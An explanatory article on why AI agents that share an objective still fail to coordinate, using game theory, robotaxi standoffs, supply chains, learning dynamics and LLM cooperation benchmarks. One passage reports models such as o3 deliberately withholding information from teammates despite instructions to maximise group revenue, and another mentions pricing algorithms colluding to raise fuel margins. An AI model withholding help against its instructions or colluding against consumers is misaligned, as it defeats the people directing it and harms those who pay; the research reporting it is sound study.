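# How AI systems with the same objective fail to coordinate: self-driving cars and supply chains

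## What counts as miscoordination between AI systems?

Miscoordination is a failure that occurs when agents pursue the same goal but their actions are incompatible. Suppose two driverless cars approach each other on a street wide enough for only one. Both have the same task, to get through without a crash. Each stops to let the other go first, so neither moves. Neither car is faulty, and either would have got through if the other had driven on. Researchers study such failures with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

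*Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection*, an article in Miami New Times, describes a bystander's video of two driverless Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection. Traffic built up behind one of them before one car turned right and drove off. The newspaper could not date the 21-second video, which does not show why the cars stopped. A software fault in both cars would have looked the same. To decide whether this was miscoordination, we need a definition precise enough to exclude such a fault.

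### Objectives, policies and payoffs

In this field, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue an objective. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A car's policy, for instance, turns camera images and other readings into steering and braking. The objective is the measure of success that the designers trained or instructed the agent to increase. "The car wants to get through" is shorthand for that measure.

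Agents share an objective when they rank every possible outcome in the same order. Game theorists call such a situation a common-interest game. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) places these games at one end of a range, with outright conflict at the other. In a common-interest game, whenever one agent's payoff (its numerical score for an outcome) increases, so does everyone else's.

In the textbook example, two drivers meet on a narrow road and must each pull to one side. In the version in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), both get a payoff of 1 if they pass each other and 0 if they collide. Each cell below gives car 1's payoff and then car 2's.

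| | Car 2 pulls left | Car 2 pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 pulls left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Car 1 pulls right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both cars get the same payoff in every cell of the table, so whatever is best for one car is best for the other. An equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can improve the result by changing only its own policy. Leaving aside policies that choose at random, the table has two equilibria, one where both cars pull left and one where both pull right. In either case, if only one car switches sides, the cars collide and the payoff drops from 1 to 0.

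In the standoff, each car can go or wait, and the good outcomes are those in which one goes and the other waits. If both wait, they are in a deadlock, a state in which each agent waits for another to move. This deadlock is not an equilibrium, because either car could end it by driving on while the other stands still. It lasts only because neither car's policy has a rule for going first.

### Falling short of the joint optimum

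*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as miscoordinating to the extent that they fall short of the best joint result despite having "a mutual and clear objective". By this definition, miscoordination comes in degrees. Two oncoming cars that each choose a side by tossing a coin will collide half the time. If passing safely is worth 1 and colliding is worth 0, their average payoff is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the best possible. This shortfall can be calculated because agents in a common-interest game agree on which outcome is best. When agents rank outcomes differently, it is much harder to name a single best outcome to measure them against.

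Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured much the same thing in the laboratory in *The Collaboration Tax*. They wrote 32 puzzles that a single language model can usually solve when it has all the information, then divided the information between two copies of the model that could exchange messages. The "tax" is the lone model's score minus the pair's. Comparing the pair with the lone model, rather than with a perfect score, keeps ordinary puzzle-solving mistakes out of the measurement. For the weakest of the 11 models tested, the success rate in pairs was roughly half the solo rate.

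Hammond and colleagues count a failure as miscoordination only if the systems have identical objectives. Two robotaxis racing for one parking space have the same goal in a loose sense, since each is trying to park there, but they rank the outcomes "car 1 parks" and "car 2 parks" in opposite orders. Hammond and colleagues call such objectives symmetric. In their example, two agents who want a prize that only one can win have no common interest in the required sense, while two team-mates who win it together or not at all have one. Even human team-mates seldom qualify completely, because each may also care about who scores the winning point. AI systems qualify more easily, since a designer can copy one objective into any number of them.

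### Conflict and collusion

Miscoordination is one of three types of failure that Hammond and colleagues distinguish by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' objectives match.

Conflict here means a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives overlap but differ. It covers any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent and worse for none, so overfishing counts as well as war. One example is GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or an allowance for pollution. Even the most advanced models tested kept the shared resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Each agent could gain by taking more for itself, a temptation that is absent from a common-interest game.

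Collusion is cooperation between systems that people wanted to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and later investigations found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The algorithms' actions fitted together very well, but motorists paid more as a result.

Miscoordination, conflict and collusion call for different remedies. If agents have identical preferences and can communicate, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow, since nobody gains by lying or deviating. In a conflict the announcement may be a bluff, and better communication among colluding sellers makes the problem worse. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, whereas greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. The measurements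 of Sun and colleagues are consistent with the prediction about miscoordination, since the tax fell steadily from their weakest models to their strongest, though it did not disappear even in the strongest.

### How far cars and supply chains share an objective

The clearest common-interest games are those in which one person or organisation deploys several agents on a single job. According to Hammond and colleagues, an owner might do this because parts of the job have to happen in different places at once, because the whole job is too complex for one agent, or so that the other agents can carry on if one breaks down. Agents with different owners can also have nearly identical interests. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two autonomous vehicles on one road, because a collision would harm both far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit either. They also ran a small driving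 experiment in which language models trained on two countries' rules for yielding got in each other's way.

Suppose that in the narrow street, the car that goes first gets 10 points, the car that goes second gets 9, and both get nothing if they block the street or crash. Each car would prefer to go first, so strictly speaking this isn't a common-interest game. But it is close to one, because going first is worth only one point more than going second, while either is worth at least nine points more than a blocked street or a crash. If both cars hang back and block the street, their disagreement over who goes first didn't cause the failure, so it is miscoordination. If they crash because both pressed for the extra point, that is closer to conflict.

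The size of that extra point depends on how the operator tunes the cars. According to MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood*, Waymo updated its software to make the cars "confidently assertive", and a company representative called the new settings necessary for expansion in busy San Francisco. The more weight a car's software puts on its own journey time, the less its objective matches that of the car opposite. Even two cars from the same company compete for time if each one's software scores only its own trip.

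Supply chains are further from the ideal of a shared objective. Each echelon, or stage, of the chain pays for the stock it holds and loses money when it runs out, so a retailer and a factory would each like the other to keep large reserves. If the two are independent firms, they rank the possible outcomes differently, and a high total cost may simply result from each looking after itself. They share an objective only if somebody makes minimizing the total cost the target for both.

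A common owner can give its ordering agents the same objective by scoring each one on the cost of the whole supply chain. If it scores each warehouse's agent on that warehouse's costs instead, the agents have competing objectives even though they belong to the same company. A contract between separate firms can have the same effect as common ownership. If the firms pool all their costs and each pays a fixed share of the total, each firm's bill is lowest exactly when the total is lowest, whatever its share. If they pool only some of their costs, their interests still conflict over the rest. The Beer Game, a simulation of a four-stage supply chain, is a common-interest game if every player's score is the chain's total cost, but not if each player is scored only on the costs of its own stage.

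### A substitution test

AI systems that share an objective can get a bad result without miscoordinating. For example, one of the cars in the narrow street might have had a dead sensor and would then have stopped no matter what was in front of it.

When two agents that share an objective fail together, changing their partners shows whether the cause was miscoordination or individual error. Each agent repeats the task with a suitable partner in place of the other. If both now succeed, the original failure was miscoordination. If either fails again, or would have failed alone, the cause was individual error.

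Suppose a drinks company uses one AI agent to order for its shops and another to run its bottling plant, and scores both on the company's total cost. The shops' agent orders in crates of 24, but the plant's agent reads every order as a number of single bottles. An order for 100 crates therefore brings 100 bottles instead of 2,400, and the shops soon run out. This is a clear case of miscoordination because the agents have the same objective, and either unit would have worked if both had used it.

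A car that waits for any oncoming vehicle within 200 metres is a doubtful case. If it meets an ordinary car at a narrow bridge and that car pauses to give way, the two block the bridge. If the other car always drives on instead, the cautious car crosses as soon as the bridge is clear, so it technically passes the test. On a busy road, however, it would wait for hours. Whether this counts as miscoordination depends on which partners are considered suitable. If a partner may make up for any weakness, almost no failure is an agent's own fault. It seems more sensible to require a competent partner of the kind the agent will ordinarily meet, and by that standard the cautious car's policy is probably the main cause of the blockage.

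Published experiments approximate the test in different ways, mostly with models from 2025. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had two copies of a language model solve a maze together, with about half the squares hidden from each copy. Most of the 32 models they tested did worse with an identical copy than alone. In one exchange, a copy of the model grok-3 gave positions as row and then column, while its partner used column and then row. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), read the same either way, so the mismatch was not immediately clear. This is the same kind of mismatch as in the crates and bottles example, although the first copy also misreported a square, so an individual error was partly responsible.

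*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for programming work, between two agents that each add a different feature to the same software and one agent that adds both. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, around 50% below the single agent. Lack of programming skill cannot explain most of this gap, because the single agent had to add the same features.

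A solo comparison shows that an agent can do the work alone, so experimenters have to swap its partners to learn whether it can do the work with others. *GPTNT* (2026) did this with a bomb-defusal game in which a "Defuser" and an "Expert" have to pool what they know. Claude Sonnet as Defuser succeeded in 39.1% of games with a copy of itself as Expert and in 40.9% with Gemini, but in only 20.9 to 32.7% with the other models. Its success depended heavily on its partner. That alone does not establish a poor fit, because the other Experts may just have been worse at the job. The results of Sun and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.869 with a copy of itself and about 0.73 with gpt-4.1-nano, a much weaker model that scored 0.352 when paired with its own copy.

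*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) came closest to the full test. Ten copies of a model each had tasks that required four pieces of information, many of them held by other agents. Agents lost nothing by asking or answering. OpenAI's o3 completed 16.9% of the tasks possible with perfect play. When the experimenters' software answered every request truthfully, o3 reached 94.9%, so it could do its own tasks well with ideal help. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 14.4% with the same help, which suggests individual error.

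The researchers also reversed the roles, so that the software issued every request and the models decided whether to answer. In this version, o3 scored only 15.2%. It gave little information even in response to perfect requests, so its low score did not come from a clash between two sound policies. Claude Sonnet 4 looks more like a case of miscoordination. It scored 90.7% when the software made the requests, 80.3% when the software answered them and 64.7% when the agents did both, though small lapses on each side account for part of the drop.

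Yadav and colleagues attribute o3's result to withholding. They found deliberate decisions to withhold in the written reasoning of the models that did poorly, though such reasoning may rationalise a choice rather than determine it. Withholding might also explain why general ability did not predict joint performance across their eight models, as it had in the puzzles of Sun and colleagues. Every agent was told to maximise the group's revenue, but its own revenue counted only the tasks it submitted itself, so helping others added nothing to it. An instruction to pursue a common goal is therefore weak evidence that agents share an objective, and an experimenter who relies on it alone may mistake a conflict for miscoordination.

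## Why does a shared goal not settle what each agent should do?

Agents that share an objective can each work out which joint results are best. But there is often more than one best joint plan, and an agent can know the goal without knowing which plan its partner is following. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

### Several equally good plans

When two oncoming cars must each pull to one side, the payoffs give neither car a reason to prefer left or right. Car 1 might try to predict car 2 by working through car 2's reasoning. The philosopher David Lewis described where this leads in *Convention* (1969). Car 2's choice depends on what it expects car 1 to do, so car 1 has to predict car 2's prediction of car 1, which itself depends on a prediction about car 2, and so on without end. However many levels car 1 works through, it still has no reason to choose one side over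 the other. The reasoning helps only when car 1 has some evidence to start from, which the reasoning itself can't supply. For example, if car 1 learns that car 2 expects it to pull left, it can infer that car 2 will pull left and do the same.

Lewis therefore reserves the term "coordination problem" for situations with at least two joint plans where any agent that abandons the plan alone does worse. If roadworks close the left side to both cars, only one plan remains. Each car can work out that the other will pull right, so they no longer face a coordination problem.

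### Focal points and conventions

People often solve coordination problems without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about such problems in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), gave experimental subjects coordination puzzles to solve without talking to one another. They knew only that everyone had the same instructions. According to Lewis, they often did much better than chance because they aimed for whichever solution stood out. Such a solution, called a focal point, has to be unique in some way that the subjects notice and expect one another to notice, but it doesn't have to be good.

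Suppose two delivery robots must meet at one of four charging points. Three are red and look the same, and a meeting at any of them is worth 10. The fourth is blue, and a meeting there is worth 9. If the robots miss each other, they get nothing. If each picks a red point at random, they meet one time in three and get about 3.3 on average. If both go to the blue point, they always meet and get 9.

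This works only if both robots' software sorts the charging points by colour. If one robot's software sorts them by distance, a different point may stand out for that robot. Lewis makes the same observation about people, who must attach similar importance to the various ways a solution can be unusual. People with similar backgrounds often do, but two AI systems from different companies may not.

In familiar situations, the solution that stands out is usually the one that worked last time. Two people who met at a café yesterday may both go back there if they need to meet again today. Lewis points out that even a made-up precedent can work. If one friend has told another a story about people who lost each other on the subway and met again at Charles Street, both may go to Charles Street when the same thing happens to them.

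When enough precedents build up, they form a convention, which each person follows because they expect the others to. A driver who has only seen Americans drive on the right can infer that an oncoming American driver has seen the same, even if the two have never seen any of the same cars. A convention is also arbitrary to some degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), most theories hold that some alternative would have been equally good. An AI driver that understood crashes perfectly therefore could not deduce which side to use in an unfamiliar country. It would have to observe the traffic or get the answer from its designers.

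### The narrow street

Cars choosing a side of the road succeed by doing the same thing, but cars that meet on a street wide enough for only one have to do different things. Lewis's example of the second kind of problem is a telephone call that cuts out. The two speakers can resume only if one calls back while the other waits.

On the street, it is much worse for both cars to go than for both to wait. Suppose the result is worth 1 if exactly one car goes, 0 if both wait, and -10 if both go and crash. Each cell below gives the payoff that both cars share.

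| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | -10 | 1 |
| **Car 1 waits** | 1 | 0 |

If somebody has assigned the roles in advance, the cars get 1 every time. Now suppose that nobody has, that both cars run the same policy, and that neither can observe anything that sets it apart from the other. The policy can then only give both cars the same probability of going, *p*. If each car makes its own random draw, the probability that exactly one goes is 2*p*(1 - *p*), and the probability that both go is *p*². The expected result is

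2*p*(1 - *p*) - 10*p*² = 2*p* - 12*p*²

Always going gives -10, and always waiting gives 0. Tossing a coin gives -2, and any *p* above 1/6 is worse than never going. The expected result has a slope of 2 - 24*p*, so it is highest at *p* = 1/12, where it is only 1/12. With this policy, both cars wait in 121 of 144 rounds (about 84%), exactly one goes in 22, and they crash in one.

Calculating from a single car's point of view gives the same answer. If the other car goes with probability *q*, going is worth 1 - 11*q* on average and waiting is worth *q*. Going is better only if *q* is below 1/12, so a car should go only when it is at least 92% sure that the other will wait. When both cars follow the best shared policy, neither can improve the average result by changing its own behaviour alone. An engineer who examined either car after a standoff would find that its caution was reasonable and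 that it needed no repair.

The worse a crash is, the more cautious the best policy is. If a crash has a value of −*c*, the best probability of going is 1/(2 + *c*), and the expected value is the same. In the telephone example, both calling at once is no worse than both waiting, so *c* is 0. Each speaker should call back half the time, and they will reconnect on half of their attempts. If *c* is 1,000, which is arguably more realistic for cars, both cars wait in 99.8% of rounds under the best shared policy.

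These percentages describe a single decision that both cars make at the same instant, but real cars can try again. If the cars repeat the round until at least one goes, a *p* of 1/12 ends the standoff in about six rounds on average, with a 1 in 23 chance of a crash. A *p* of 1/100 reduces that chance to 1 in 199 but takes about 50 rounds. How much the delay matters depends on whether a round lasts a tenth of a second or ten seconds. Real cars can also see each other start to move and brake in time, so they can usually avoid a collision even when both go. The one-round model explains how two well-designed cars can get stuck, but it cannot predict how often they will or for how long.

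### Best replies and team reasoning

In both of these games, the best plans are tied. The Hi-Lo game tests whether the difficulty remains when one plan is better than all the others. Two agents each choose High or Low, and again both get the payoff in the cell.

| | Partner chooses High | Partner chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses High** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses Low** | 0 | 1 |

Standard game theory does not recommend High, even though it looks like the obvious choice. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that virtually everyone chooses High in experiments. In standard theory, each agent chooses its best reply to what it expects the other to do. High is the best reply if the partner will choose High with a probability above 1/3. But the partner has a reason to choose High only if it expects the first agent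 to do so, so the reasoning is circular. Two agents that each expect Low will both choose Low, and both expectations will be correct. *Team Reasoning* notes a third equilibrium, in which each agent chooses High with probability 1/3 and Low with probability 2/3. Its average payoff is only 2/3, which is less than the payoff when both agents choose Low.

Making the agents care more about each other would not help them coordinate. Gold and Colman show this by giving each agent a new payoff that is a weighted average of its own and its partner's. In Hi-Lo, the two payoffs are equal in every cell, so any weighting leaves the payoff table unchanged.

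Another suggestion is that an agent with no information about its partner should assume the partner is equally likely to choose High or Low. High is then worth 1 on average and Low only 1/2. Gold and Colman reject this argument as self-defeating, because a partner that accepted it would choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption. Cognitive hierarchy theory is a related psychological account of how people actually think: some players choose at random, others choose High because they expect a random partner, and more sophisticated players choose High because they expect a partner of the second kind. Gold and Colman object that this explains a sensible choice by assuming that some player is not thinking. That is a serious objection to a theory of rationality, but it matters less to an engineer, who only needs both agents to choose High.

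The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed a different solution, called team reasoning. An agent using it asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what my partner will do?" It looks for the plan that is best for the group and, if there is only one such plan, does its part. In Hi-Lo the best plan is for both to choose High, so each does.

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about when a person will reason like this. For Bacharach, it depends on whether the person happens to see the situation as a problem for "us", and someone who does may act for the team without being sure that the others will. Sugden requires some assurance that the others are reasoning the same way. In his later work, he also accepts any convention that leaves everyone better off than they could guarantee for themselves alone, so both players choosing Low can count as a solution.

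Critics of team reasoning can reply that it replaces one uncertainty with another, because an agent may not know whether its partner is a team reasoner. If the partner is not, choosing High may earn nothing. It is also unclear why a rational individual should adopt the group's point of view. Gold and Colman consider the obstacles to proving that rationality requires it "probably insuperable", and suggest that the reason would have to be moral.

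Both objections are much weaker when one company designs all the agents, because it can build team reasoning into them, but they remain strong when agents from different companies meet. In either case, team reasoning still works only if there is a single best plan. Two cars using team reasoning in the narrow street would both calculate that one of them should go first, but could not determine which.

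### The best-paying plan and the safest plan

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished two ways one equilibrium can be more attractive than another. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every agent a higher payoff than any other. It is risk dominant, roughly, if agents have more to lose by being the only one to depart from it than by being the only one to depart from the alternative. Gold and Colman illustrate the difference with a version of the Stag Hunt by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. The first number in each cell is the hunter's payoff and the second is the partner's.

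| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunter hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Hunting stag together gives both hunters their highest payoff, but a hunter who switches to hare while the partner hunts stag loses only 1, while one who switches to stag while the partner hunts hare loses 7. For games of this size, Harsanyi and Selten's test multiplies the two hunters' losses, which gives 1 for stag and 49 for hare. The larger product makes hare the safer equilibrium. A hunter should go for the stag only if at least 7/8 sure that the partner will too.

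Harsanyi and Selten at first proposed that rational players should always choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium if there is one. Aumann objected that even an explicit agreement to hunt stag might be worthless. A hunter who intends to hunt hare gets 8 if the partner goes after the stag and only 7 otherwise, so he would make the same promise as an honest hunter. Harsanyi gave up the principle because of this argument.

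The Stag Hunt is not strictly a common-interest game, because when the hunters choose differently, one eats and the other goes hungry. Suppose instead that they share everything they catch equally, so that a mismatch gives each of them 4. A hunter who abandons the stag plan alone now loses 5, and one who abandons the hare plan alone loses 3, so the equilibrium with the highest payoff is also the safer one. A hunter does better by choosing stag if the probability that the partner will do so is above 3/8, rather than 7/8 as before. Aumann's objection also no longer applies, because a hunter who plans to hunt hare now does better if the partner does too.

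The same is true of every game in which two agents have two options each and always get identical payoffs. A mismatch lowers the payoff more from the better equilibrium than from the worse one, so the better one passes Harsanyi and Selten's test. A fully shared objective therefore removes one obstacle to coordination, but each agent still needs a reason to expect its partner to choose correctly.

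A shared goal can also leave one agent needing much more confidence than the other before it cooperates. Payoffs that Lewis uses could describe a factory and a retailer that both want to maximise the supply chain's total profit. If the retailer sends early forecasts and the factory cuts its reserve stock, the chain gains 3. If they do neither, it gains 1. If the retailer sends forecasts but the factory keeps its reserve, the chain gains 0. If the factory cuts its reserve without forecasts, the chain runs out of goods and loses 26. The factory should therefore cut its reserve only if it is more than 90% sure that the forecasts will come, while the retailer should send them if there is more than a 1 in 30 chance that the factory will cut its reserve. Both have good reason to act differently despite their shared objective, and a cautious factory may keep the chain's gain at 1 when 3 was possible.

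### Learning to coordinate without shared labels

Agents that meet repeatedly can create a focal point where there was none. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, looked for the best way to do this in repeated games between players with identical preferences. In some of these games, the players have no shared labels for their options, so they cannot agree in advance to "choose A". Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, explain that players in indistinguishable positions must then use the same policy and treat alike any options they cannot tell apart. At the start, they can only choose at random.

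Suppose two robots need to tune to the same radio channel. There are two unmarked channels, and each robot can see afterwards which one the other chose. In the first round they match half the time. If they miss, they will miss again if both stay or both switch, so they have to keep choosing at random until they match. They have a seven in eight chance of matching within three rounds. Once they match, they have a precedent, and both can stay on the channel that worked.

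With three channels the robots do better. They match in the first round only a third of the time, but if they miss, exactly one channel remains that neither has tried. Because that channel is unique, both move to it, and they are certain to match from the second round onwards. Haller and Crawford found that in other games the best policy sometimes includes early moves that are bad whatever the partner does, because those moves may create a useful precedent.

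Goyal and Janssen object that agents can follow the same precedent in different ways. After the two-channel robots match, they could both stay where they are or both switch channels every round, and either policy would keep them matched. If one robot stays and the other alternates, they lose contact. The robots therefore need a prior convention about how to follow a precedent. The objection does not apply to the three-channel game because that game has only one best policy.

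A longer record of success does not settle what each agent should do next, because any finite series of matches fits both "stay forever" and "stay until tomorrow, then switch". Statistical learning does not guarantee an answer either. Goyal and Janssen describe a player who initially believes that the partner will switch to left at some point and assigns zero probability to "always right". However many times the partner chooses right, this player can keep expecting the switch and never coordinate.

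The objection is logically sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on the agents. A designer can make "stay with what worked" the default, and most people seem to have that default already. But people don't always find the best policy. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* reports evidence of optimal learning when the experimenters kept the task simple and limited the available information. Irrelevant information and complexity hindered learning, and subjects did not reliably use the best policy even when there was only one.

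Precedent is harder to apply when the agents need different roles. In an example from Lewis, one friend phones another, the line drops, and the caller rings back. The next day the other friend makes the call and the line drops again. "Do what we did before" could mean that the same person rings back as yesterday, or that whoever made the call does. Lewis adds that a longer history can resolve the ambiguity if only one of these readings fits all the earlier cases. Two cars that have never met have no shared history, so they need a convention that covers all cars.

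### Reasoning about a copy

Identical agents are much more common among machines than among people. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can copy software easily and spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. An agent that knows its partner is a copy might therefore assume that the partner will make the same choice it does, and skip the selection problem.

People reason like this too, and Gold and Colman report that most decision theorists consider it a mistake. One person's choice may be evidence of what a similar person will do, but it does not cause it. But two copies of a program that involves no randomness must produce the same output if they receive the same inputs. A designer who chooses the policy is then choosing for both, and the only possible outcomes are those in which both do the same thing.

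| Game | Result if both copies choose the first option | Result if both choose the second | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving side (left or right) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hi-Lo (High or Low) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Narrow street (go or wait) | -10 | 0 | 1 |

When the actions must match, the copies do as well as possible. Either side of the road works, and in Hi-Lo both choose High without any circular reasoning. In the narrow street, the same inference leads each car to wait. That is the better of the two outcomes they can reach, but it leaves them in a deadlock. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two identical robots that start midway between two charging bays, each with room for one. If the robots share any non-random policy, both head for the same bay.

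Randomness can make the copies act differently, as it does in the narrow street with *p* = 1/12, but only if each copy draws its random numbers independently. Two copies whose random-number generators start from the same value will go together or wait together every time.

Copies can also take different roles if they observe something different. In Lewis's telephone example, both speakers can follow the rule "call back if you made the original call", which leads one to call and the other to wait. In the street, "go first if you are heading uphill" would do the same. Tie-breaking rules like these are an obvious remedy, but they have to refer to a difference between the cars that both can detect. Qi and colleagues note that simply programming a car to claim priority fails when it meets a copy, because both cars then claim it.

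In the researchers' own method, each agent keeps both acceptable plans open and uses a number, its "opinion", to represent how far it leans towards one of them. It adjusts this number as it watches the other agent. When the two plans are nearly balanced, the equations amplify small differences, so a slight early movement by one agent can tip both towards the same plan. In their earlier work on two aircraft that had to swap places, the aircraft sometimes circled each other clockwise and sometimes anticlockwise, without communicating or following fixed priorities. The analysis covers only two agents at a time and assumes that the other agent is willing to carry out one of the acceptable plans.

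## How does training produce agents that work only with familiar partners?

Designers can write some of an agent's rules by hand, but most modern agents learn their policies through training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that led to high rewards. Agents that share one reward have the same objective, and when trained together they usually find a joint plan that works. That plan may not be the best one, and it may work only among the agents that found it.

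### Two learners and one reward

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied pairs of agents that repeatedly play a common-interest game without knowing its payoffs at first. Each agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) of what each of its actions, *a*, is worth. After choosing *a* and receiving a reward *r*, it moves the estimate part of the way towards *r*:

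*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + λ(*r* - *Q*(*a*))

The learning rate λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. An agent that learns this way and ignores its partner is an independent learner. One of the games, the climbing game, shows how two such learners can miss the best plan. Each cell gives the payoff both agents receive.

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses C |
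|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 11 | -30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | -30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 chooses C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best plan is for both agents to choose A. But in the early rounds, both explore by choosing more or less at random. With a random partner, agent 1 averages about -6.3 with A, -5.7 with B and 1.7 with C. Agent 2 averages about -6.3, -7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore come to prefer C, which gives the pair 5.

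The agents have no reason to stay at 5, because it is not an equilibrium. While agent 2 chooses C, agent 1 can get 6 by switching to B. Agent 2 can then get 7 by switching to B too, and there they stop. Whoever now tries A alone gets -30, so the pair can reach 11 only if both switch to A in the same round.

Continued exploration does little to help. Suppose both agents have settled on B, but each still tries A in 5% of rounds and C in another 5%. They both try A in only one round in 400. When agent 1 tries A, it meets B 90% of the time and loses 30, and it meets A only 5% of the time and gains 11, so its estimate for A settles near 0.05 × 11 - 0.9 × 30 = -26.45.

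In another game, Claus and Boutilier gave the agents two best plans worth 10 each, a safe plan worth 2, and a penalty *k* if the agents chose different best plans. Against a random partner, an action from one of the best plans averages (10 + *k*)/3 and the safe action averages 2/3, so the safe action looks better whenever *k* is below -8. Pairs reached a best plan less often as the penalty grew, and at -100 the researchers considered it virtually certain that pairs would settle on the safe plan. Cars that learn in simulation could become too cautious for the same reason, since a crash is far worse than a delay.

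### Credit assignment and the moving target

An agent that gets -30 after choosing A cannot tell from the reward whether A was a bad choice or only scored badly because its partner chose B. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each action contributed to a result. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, explain why it is hard for independent learners. When the reward for an action changes, a teammate may have adopted a new policy or may just be trying something out, or the environment itself may be random.

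Suppose that in the climbing game, when both agents chose B, they received 14 half the time and 0 the other half. The average reward would still be 7. But an agent that had received 14, 0 and -30 for choosing B would have to work out that the difference between 14 and 0 came from chance, while the -30 came from its partner's choice.

The value of each action keeps changing because the partner is also learning. For agent 1, C is worth 1.7 on average while agent 2 explores, 5 when agent 2 settles on C, and 0 once agent 2 moves to B, even though the payoff table stays the same. As Matignon and colleagues note, the usual proofs that a single learner will find the best policy assume an environment whose behaviour stays fixed, which is not the case when another agent is learning.

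Adding agents makes this worse. If each of *n* agents explores independently with probability ε, the probability that at least one is exploring in a given round is 1 - (1 - ε)ⁿ. With ε at 10%, that is 19% of rounds for two agents and 65% for ten. Teammates that adapt too quickly to one agent's exploration can then destabilize one another's learning, even though no agent has really changed its policy.

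Claus and Boutilier tested "joint action learners", which see each other's actions and store a separate value for every combination of actions. In a simple matching game, these agents coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners. They still chose actions by averaging the stored values over what the partner seemed likely to do. Storing every combination also takes much more memory. In an example from Matignon and colleagues, seven agents with six actions each need 42 values per situation if they learn independently, while a table of every combination has 6⁷ entries, or 279,936.

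Developers can also train the agents centrally. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the training software uses information about the whole system, although each agent later acts on its own observations alone. One method of this kind treats the value of a joint action as the sum of one value per agent. This handles credit assignment well when the agents' contributions add up, but in the climbing game they do not. A sum could fit that game only if the payoffs for (A, A) and (B, B) had the same total as the payoffs for (A, B) and (B, A), but the totals are 18 and -60.

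Agents do better there if they are optimistic, rating each action by the best reward it has ever brought. Both then rate A at 11 and choose it. But optimism fails in the random version, where B has sometimes brought a reward of 14 and so looks better than A. Optimism also doesn't help agents choose between two equally good plans, because the actions in both get the same rating. Matignon and colleagues stress this problem.

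### Hidden information over many steps

In the games so far, all players choose once, at the same time, with nothing to observe beforehand. Driving and ordering stock involve many steps, and each agent sees only part of the situation. Researchers model such tasks as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' actions. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) define a Dec-POMDP by nine items, which a supply chain can illustrate.

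| Symbol | Meaning | In a supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | the possible states of the world | all stock, orders and goods in transit |
| *n* | the number of agents | one for each echelon |
| *A*ᵢ | the actions open to agent *i* | how much to order |
| *O*ᵢ | the observations agent *i* can receive | its own stock and incoming orders |
| *T* | the probability of each next state, given the current state and all actions | deliveries and new customer demand |
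| *U*ᵢ | the probability of each observation, given the new state and all actions | stock records, with any errors |
| *R* | the single reward that all agents share | minus the chain's total cost |
| *H* | the number of steps | weeks of operation |
| γ | the discount factor, which sets the weight of later rewards | how much next month's costs count today |

Agent *i*'s policy, πᵢ, chooses its next action from everything it has observed and done so far. The agents together try to maximise the expected value of the rewards,

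*J*(π) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹*r*_H]

where π stands for all the policies combined and E for the average over chance events.

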